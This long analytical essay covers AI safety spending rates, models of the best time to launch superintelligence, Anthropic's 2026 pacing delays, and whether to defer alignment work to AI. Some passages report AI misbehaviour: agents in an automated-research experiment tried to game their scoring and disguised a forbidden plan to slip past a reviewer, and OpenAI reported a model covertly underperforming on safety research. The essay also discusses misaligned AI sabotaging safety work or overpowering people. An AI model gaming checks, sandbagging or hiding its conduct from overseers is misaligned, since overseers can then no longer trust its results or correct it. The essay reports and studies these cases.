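A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if AGI is decades away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with only a few years left has no time to save.

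In the model, the best plan usually did 5% to 15% better than one that spent only the investment returns, so spending at the wrong rate was not disastrous.

Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of a warning period, when everyone knows that AGI is about to arrive and the funder can quickly spend its remaining money. If the funder could spend 10% of the money in a six-month warning period, the plan did 36% better than with no warning. If it could spend 20% over a year, the plan did 56% better. The warning period also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, even though it gave the funder a reason to save. They suspected that the warning worked like extra money, and richer funders in the model spend a larger share each year.

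However, the warning-period figures are doubtful because, as the economist Philip Trammell pointed out, they depend on the units of money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 in normal times and 0.05 during the warning. Entering $100 million as 100 makes the normal result about three times the warning result, while entering it as 100,000,000 makes it 100 times the warning result. Cook replied that this mistake did not affect the main results, which assumed no warning period.

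### More than one funder

Trammell's broader objection was that the model describes what someone who controls the entire budget should do. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the other funders will respond, which makes the problem one of game theory.

Suppose two funders have $100 million each, and the best plan for their combined money is to spend 10%, or $20 million, this year. If one is impatient and spends $30 million regardless, the other should spend nothing. The advice to spend 10% is then wrong for both. If one funder spends early, others may also cut back, so that the total hardly changes. Cook answered that most funders worried about AI risk share the same goal, so it is reasonable to treat them as one funder.

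Other readers asked whether there were enough good projects to fund. The model assumes that more money always buys more research, but a funder who quadruples spending might run out of useful projects or damage the field's reputation by wasting money. Cook and Corlouer thought their biggest omission was research funded by others. If companies and universities will solve most of the problem anyway, it matters less when these funders spend.

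The estimate also started from $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, within weeks of the model's publication. According to the model, funders with less money should generally spend a smaller share of it each year, so the collapse changed the advice.

The forecasts have instead moved earlier. In 2022, the earliest median date in the table was 2030. In 2026, Dario Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. That is one company head's opinion, not a median forecast, but for anyone who agrees with it, the most relevant row of the table is the first, where the best rates are 25% to 35%.

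### When to launch a dangerous system

All these calculations take the date of AGI as fixed. If developers can choose when to launch it, they can wait for safety to improve, but people remain exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

Damon Binder modelled this choice in 2021. Superintelligence might cause human extinction when it is launched, but if it goes well it protects humanity from everything else, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that humanity survives until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Each year of waiting lowers the first and raises the second. People should therefore keep waiting as long as:

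**yearly percentage rise in the chance of a safe launch > yearly background risk of extinction**

The best time to launch is when the two are equal. If the risk from a launch falls at a steady rate k, this happens once the risk is down to:

**m ÷ (k + m)**

Here m is the yearly background risk. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk is just under 1%. A launch risk that starts at 20% takes 29 years to fall that far.

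Binder noticed that a single country or company would accept more danger than humanity as a whole should. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war that humanity would survive. By the same formula, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. Better safety research could then backfire, because a technique that cut the launch risk from 20% to 8% would lead this government to launch at once, when the best plan for humanity would be to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

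### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considered each person's risk of dying instead of the risk of human extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compared launching it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life, and had to choose between an immediate launch and none at all, would accept a 97% chance that the launch killed everyone:

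**1 − 40/1,400 = 97%**

If the gain were only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

When people can also wait for safety to improve, the best rule is almost the same as Binder's. They should launch once the risk falls to:

**(m − m′) ÷ (k + m)**

Now m is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 (2.5%), and m′ is the yearly chance afterwards, 1/1,400. The table shows this formula's results and the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

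| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

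Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If safety hardly improves, people die of ordinary causes during the wait while the risk from AI barely falls. If it improves very fast, the risk becomes small within a year or two and there is no reason to wait longer. The optimal delay is longest between these extremes, when a high risk falls slowly but steadily.

Bostrom's model gives much shorter delays than Binder's, mainly because it uses a background risk 25 times as high. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is eight months with Bostrom's background risk and 29 years with Binder's.

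The best launch date also depends on who is deciding. By the same formula, if risk falls 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years would accept a launch risk of 48%, while someone who expects to live 60 more would accept 13%. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. Giving their interests extra weight, as some ethical theories recommend, would make the best date earlier.

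Bostrom then added assumptions about what people care about, one at a time. These are the results when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each future year 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | none | 6.7 years |
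| Extra years matter less to people who already expect many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With all three assumptions, the launch still has an 18% to 21% chance of killing everyone. Launching is the best choice in the model because safety is improving too slowly to justify the additional deaths from other causes during a longer delay.

### A burst of progress once AGI exists

In the main version of the model, Bostrom divided the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers can build AGI, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. During the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so Bostrom assumed that safety would improve very quickly for a while.

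In one scenario where AGI already exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% for one year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after 0.3 years and about 10% after 1.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years, because five more years would lower the risk only to 8%.

Bostrom ran eight such scenarios with seven starting risks each. A pause was best in 44 of the 56 cases, usually lasting a few months or a few years. In 32 of those 44, the best pause ended exactly when one of the assumed stages ended. The pause lengths therefore mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom chose and are not evidence that 1.3 years would be enough.

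If developers can also speed up the first phase, the best plan is often to reach AGI sooner and pause before launching it. If AGI would normally arrive in ten years, the risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summed up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

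This advice assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large if developers had rushed, and that they would be willing to stop once they had AGI. Byrnes expected them to be unwilling, because in the last stage every developer would fear being overtaken. Some evidence suggests there would be a burst, since early safety research has been more useful when researchers could test it on working systems. But that evidence doesn't show whether progress would be 70% a year or 7%.

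Bostrom also tried a version in which nobody knows the starting risk and researchers test the system as they improve it. The tests are weak by design, since a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe fails each one only 10% of the time. The best launch date depends on the results, and is sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and reduced the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortened the wait by two years and slightly raised the risk.

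With better medicine, fewer people would die while waiting, so the best pause would be longer. If ordinary death rates fell to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause in the first scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a system that starts with a 50% risk.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Future generations who would never be born if humanity died out get no weight. In a 2003 paper that did count them, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Binder's model is closer to the 2003 paper, which is a second reason its waits are so long.

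Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected strongly to this restriction. One said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another reader defended it, arguing that most people mainly care about themselves and the family and friends they already have.

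Another objection was that even people alive today want more than long and healthy lives. They may want their children to be happy, the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for others might lead people who love their grandchildren to prefer a later launch, and people who love their elderly parents to prefer an earlier one. The wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which Bostrom has not done.

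Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and treats it as one part of a fuller judgement. He also says the paper does not support any particular policy by itself. One reader still expected people to quote it as a general argument for speeding up AI.

The models also assume that people can choose a launch date and keep to it. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered more. Development might move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

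Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer less risky than one imposed by governments, because it ends naturally when a rival catches up. Such a pause can't be long, though, since the leader is only a few months ahead.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic tried something similar in November 2026. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the announcement calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

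Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a law requiring all leading developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause impossible and undesirable, because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. The aim is to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, as Amodei also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

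Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these steps would gain. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thought was slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run waits.

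In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Step | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
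| 90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 5 months later | not given |

Lifland estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, so the table lists 3.5 months for the 60-day wait and 5 months for the 90-day wait. The estimates assume that developers wait after every new model throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, which is why a 60-day wait can cause a delay of four months. But each wait slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

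The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right. Lifland also says the longer-wait figures are highly uncertain.

In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock concluded that the new proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from extremely powerful ones, as Häggström supposed, the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

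Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America is not that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. Amodei mentions such agreements but seems to expect American measures to achieve most of the reduction in risk.

### What a short delay can achieve

The figure of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. A delay can also be useful if people get more safety work done before then. For example, Anthropic could spend the six weeks making its models harder to steal, which would be valuable even if its rivals did not slow down.

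Bostrom's assumed rates give a rough idea of how much difference the time could make. They describe the danger from AGI, so applying them to Anthropic's next model is only an illustration. The illustration assumes that the risk is 20%.

| Extra time for safety work | Risk if it falls 10% a year | Risk if it falls 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 19.99% | 19.8% |
| 14 days | 19.9% | 19.1% |
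| Six weeks | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| One year | 18% | 6% |

The faster rate applies only when researchers have the finished system to study. Anthropic's six-week delay comes before the next model exists, which in Bostrom's terms is the less useful time. The 14-day wait comes after training, when researchers can test the new model, but it is much shorter.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a false public promise would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. When Anthropic announced earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all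 the leading companies. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### Which numbers decide the answer

Death rates and investment returns are the only important inputs to these models that come from long records. The researchers had to guess nearly all the others. Cotton-Barratt collected five to eight guesses for each input, all from colleagues at one institute. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, and they urged readers to use their own guesses instead.

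The rate of safety progress matters most for decisions about delay. If the risk falls by 1% a year, then under Bostrom's formula, launching is best at any risk below 69%. If it falls by 50% a year, the limit is 3.4%. Measuring the rate requires estimating the risk at two dates. After a year, a risk of 20% would be 18% if it fell by 10% a year, and 10% if it fell by 50% a year. Given METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods, probably nobody could tell 18% from 10%.

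The starting risk is just as uncertain. Yudkowsky considers disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, while Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest model is zero for a 5% starting risk and 15.5 years for a 95% starting risk.

More evidence could eventually narrow these ranges, but it can't determine how much weight to give future generations. That choice accounts for much of the difference between waiting eight months and waiting 29 years.

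The models also leave out how spending and delay interact. Cook and Corlouer's funder can buy safety research but can't postpone AGI. In Binder's and Bostrom's models, people can postpone the launch, but safety improves at the same rate however much anyone spends. But the value of a delay depends on how much safety work people do during it. If they do none, the first row of Bostrom's table applies, and waiting only adds deaths from other causes.

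## Leaving AI safety research to later AI systems

AI is making research labour cheaper, which gives people who want to defer AI safety work a better argument than Hanson or Ord had. If AI systems will soon do in weeks what takes researchers years, human work today may add little. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, some AI companies already make automated alignment research a key part of their safety efforts. Alignment research is the part of safety work concerned with getting AI to pursue the intended aims.

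### If research sped up as fast as task length

METR tracks AI progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

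Suppose that research speed doubled at the same rate. By the wait calculation, a project that would take 24 months with today's tools would finish earliest if it started in about 8 months, and it would end about 13 months from now. A ten-year project would finish earliest if it started in 16 months, and it would end less than two years from now. If this were right, hardly any long safety project would be worth starting today.

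The trend looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons of individual models are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

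### Longer tasks are not the same as faster research

A model with a longer time horizon can do harder tasks, but it may not do any particular task faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole.

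Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For the AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

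Some more direct evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

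Task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up by far less than that over roughly the same period. The table applies the wait calculation to the 24-month project, using METR's range as if it were the yearly growth in research speed.

| Research speed each year multiplies by | Best wait | Finish, counted from today | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
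| 10 (if it follows task length) | 8 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 19.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 23 months | 1 month |
| 1.3 | none | 24 months | none |

The calculation also assumes a team keeps the tools it starts with. Most researchers can switch to a better model halfway through a project, as the astronomers who rented their computers could. Even if speed doubles every 3.6 months, a team that starts now and always uses the newest model finishes the 24-month project in 9 months. If it waits 8 months first, it finishes in about 11.5 months, including the wait.

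### Checking the results, and a deadline that moves

Someone also has to check what the AI produces. If checking takes the last 12 of the 24 months and AI doesn't speed it up, a team that keeps its first set of tools finishes after 21.5 months instead of 13, even on the fastest trend. However fast the AI gets, the project takes at least the 12 months of checking. Software proofs are an exception because a computer checks them, though people still have to decide what to prove.

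Shah and colleagues expect AI to also speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI more able, which brings the danger closer. Suppose a dangerous system is four years away at today's research speed. If capabilities research doubles in speed every 3.6 months, the system arrives in 12 months. The team that waited 8 months and then didn't upgrade its tools finishes its safety project in month 13, one month too late. The team that started at once and kept upgrading finishes in month 9.

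If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, whichever would have finished first still does, as long as both begin now. Deferring safety research gives up part of any lead it would have had. Deferring could still make sense if AI sped up safety research much more than capabilities research, so the relative speedup matters more than either speedup alone.

### AI researchers reduce ten known faults

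AI can already do one kind of safety research well, which is reducing faults that are already well understood. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude agents to work on ten common faults in small AI models, including deception, making things up, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once another AI had approved its code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault and posted the result for the other agents to read. The agents could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected any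 method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times the size. The methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to study their setup, the complete version closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

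Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods. They proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the computers that trained the small models, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

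The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people had one attempt each and could not improve an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in an audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. This trial is closer to what deferral would require, because future AI would have to help align systems stronger than itself. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only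 the ten faults.

A monitor caught the agents trying to cheat 39 times across 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursued a high score harder might tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

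They also expect harder faults to slow the method down. A fault that appears only after days of work takes much longer to test than one that shows up in a short conversation. If each test took a week instead of about half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. There is no test for faults that nobody has noticed yet. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

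### Choosing what to work on

AI has done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model's score could be luck.

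Newer models have not clearly improved. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two other new models scored near chance. This suggests that models' judgement of safety research isn't improving nearly as fast as their time horizons, though the test has too few pairs to show that models are getting worse.

Models showed similar weaknesses in other tests. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

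*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which six language models generated more than 90,000 research proposals based on AI research published up to 2025. The researchers compared these proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered the same topics and methods as the human papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed than the human papers, and they gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper.

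Poor judgement matters less when ideas can be tested quickly. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. A team deciding how to spend five years on a theory needs to choose well the first time, unlike an agent that can test another idea in half an hour.

People may also find it hard to tell whether an AI system doing research is performing as well as it can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

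### Will capabilities research speed up first?

Jan Wehner, an AI safety researcher, has forecast that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Wehner compared five areas of capabilities research with five areas of safety research on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can measure success, how much the work depends on new insights, and whether it needs more computing power or more labour. Each area's score on each factor, from 1 to 10, combines Wehner's ratings with those of three AI models, and a higher score means that AI should speed up the area sooner.

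| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 5.9 | Software that lets models act as agents | 7.4 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 5.8 | More efficient training | 7.1 |
| Understanding models' inner workings | 5.5 | Producing training data | 6.2 |
| Supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check | 4.8 | Training after the first stage | 6.2 |
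| Alignment theory | 4.0 | Better methods for the first stage | 5.4 |
| **Average** | **5.2** | **Average** | **6.5** |

Capabilities research scores better mainly because its results are easier to measure. An engineer can see within hours whether a change made training cheaper, but no single number shows whether a theory of alignment is promising. AI companies also have more financial reason to automate capabilities research. And a misaligned AI would have more reason to sabotage safety work than capabilities work.

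The main factor favouring safety research is computing power. Capabilities research often has to wait for expensive training runs, so extra AI labour helps it less. Wehner gave this factor the same weight as the ease of measuring success, and the two nearly cancel out. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the difference between the averages from 1.2 to about 0.1. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and calls the weights very uncertain.

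Which kind of research speeds up first could matter a great deal, even if both eventually do. Wehner describes a world where capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. In those two years, developers would make as much progress as they would in 20 years at today's pace, while alignment researchers would make about two years' worth. In the opposite case, where alignment research speeds up first, researchers would solve the main alignment problems before developers needed the answers.

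Wehner would try to influence whether safety or capabilities research is automated first. His preferred proposal is for safety-minded researchers and engineers to build tools that automate safety research, though these might also speed up capabilities research. Researchers could also make progress in safety easier to measure, and companies could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it for capabilities research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of this last proposal.

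### Does human work add to AI's work or multiply it?

People who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about how much today's research will matter. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel attributes this disagreement to two views of how human and AI work combine.

In the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it:

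**total = human work + AI work**

If people do 10 units of research now and AI later does 990, doubling the human research raises the total from 1,000 to 1,010, only 1% more. People might as well wait, or spend the time finding ways to safely get useful work out of AI.

In the multiplicative view, people will direct and judge the work of AI researchers, as a professor supervises students. What they can get from AI then depends on how well they understand the subject:

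**total = human understanding × AI work**

If human understanding is 10 and AI work is 100, the total is again 1,000. If people first double their understanding, the total doubles to 2,000. Under this view, early research becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper, contrary to the assumption behind the case for deferral.

One reader replied that supervising AI the way a professor supervises students would not be the bottleneck for long. The reader thought fear of using the strongest models would hold people back more, so researchers should work on ways to monitor and control AI, which would also help with every other problem. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can say when such methods have made a model safe enough, and that measuring it would require basic research. The reader answered that a safety team can still compare two specific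 plans and say which worries it more.

Another reader said they found language models useful mainly on subjects they already almost understood, because they could then recognise a wrong answer. This supports the multiplicative view, although one person's experience is weak evidence.

The experiments fit the additive view for some work and the multiplicative view for the rest. Human ideas didn't help the agents reduce the ten faults, but people had chosen the faults, and earlier researchers had built most of the tests the agents needed as targets. Where no test exists and someone has to judge the ideas, as in TASTE, AI still seems to need people who understand the subject.

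### The cost of safety may rise before it falls

Deferral also looks more attractive if making AI safe gets steadily easier. Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term *safety tax* for how much developers have to invest to keep a system of a given ability safe, and he expects it to rise at first.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for preventing human extinction to be fairly low for the first AGI systems, because systems about as capable as people would struggle to build up a base of power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. He expects the tax to be highest for systems moderately more capable than people, which could do far more damage. He expects it to fall again for much stronger systems, because by then researchers, helped by AI, will have worked out general methods for building minds that are safe by design.

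The middle period is also when AI is most likely to speed up some fields far more than others, because earlier AI can't get far ahead in any field and later AI should be able to help with almost all of them. If AI speeds up capabilities research first, the safety tax rises further, because developers need more safety work to keep up with each advance. The tax falls if AI speeds up safety research first.

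Someone who wants to wait until safety takes few resources would therefore first have to get through the period when it takes the most. Cotton-Barratt advises preparing for that period by laying the political groundwork for accepting a high safety tax, while still working on the safety of early AGI. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about this picture, and it depends on AI eventually becoming good at questions that nobody can settle by experiment. One reader estimated only a 30% or 40% chance that, without a special effort by developers, superintelligence would reason well enough about philosophy to avoid a catastrophe.

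Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" when AI can improve safety dramatically but can't yet overpower people, given the precautions in place. If developers can slow down only once, they would gain the most by doing it then, because AI could do much of the safety work during the extra time. This resembles Bostrom's advice to pause once AGI exists.

But there may be no such period, because AI might become able to overpower people before it becomes very useful for safety research. Progress might also be so fast that the period lasts only weeks. And even if AI can do the work, people might not be able to get it to do so honestly. Carlsmith takes these worries seriously but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help now. The leaders of MIRI are more pessimistic. In Carlsmith's account, they expect that AI can't help much until people have made great progress on alignment themselves, and that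 people may have to enhance their own intelligence first.

### Problems that will not wait for AI help

Even if superintelligence is safe, it may arrive too late to help with some problems. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a period when AI produces a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They accept that some work can wait until then. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs manually has little long-term value. They think preparing for nanotechnology can wait too, though they would still like a few people to learn about it now.

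Other problems arrive before AI can solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence developed later would not help anyone else if that group controlled it. AI could also spread persuasive falsehoods before people have AI that can reliably counter them.

For some problems, the chance to act passes early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons and expect to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years, so the next could still be in force when superintelligence arrives.

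Work can also take years for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. AI could draft a treaty in a minute, but that would do little to shorten negotiations between governments that distrust each other. Officials also have to learn about AI before they can make good decisions about it. Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already hold their positions.

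An agreement may also become impossible once people know who has won. Suppose two countries think that one of them will control superintelligence, but neither knows which. Both might prefer a guaranteed share of power to a chance at all of it, and so agree in advance that the winner will respect the loser and share power with it. The winner would have no reason to make that agreement later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the agreement would have to be binding, and it isn't clear how anyone could enforce it against a country with superintelligence.

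These arguments are mostly about politics, so they don't show that technical research has to start early. But alignment research can't wait for aligned superintelligence, because someone has to do that research before aligned superintelligence can exist. People can leave to AI only the work that earlier, weaker systems can do safely.

### Which work to leave until later

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments, conceptual research, and engineering to make a particular system more aligned. Experiments are the easiest for AI to take over, because they need much the same abilities as capabilities research. Companies are developing those abilities anyway, so Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry. Researchers can leave many large experiments with checkable results until AI can run them cheaply, except for work that people need before they can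 trust the AI that would do it.

Conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment means and how to measure it, has to start earlier. AI is harder to train for this work because nobody has a reliable sign of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts designing tests as conceptual work, and thinks it will matter more once AI can run huge numbers of experiments. Researchers may still have to run some experiments themselves, because good concepts are hard to develop without any.

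The engineering work falls in between. AI can help by checking training data or supervising a model during training. A model that truly cared about being aligned might help improve itself, but people would first have to be confident that it was aligned well enough.

Work on institutions and laws should mostly come early, for the reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse give. Some of that work also determines how soon AI can help. Forethought noted that in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful public models. Governments can change the rules on using these models and train their staff now.

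Technical researchers can prepare too, by collecting data, writing precise questions for AI to work on, and building ways to monitor AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting AI's help even a few months sooner could be very valuable when progress is fast. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post would also work on problems where a few years of human effort could make it easy for AI to speed up progress.
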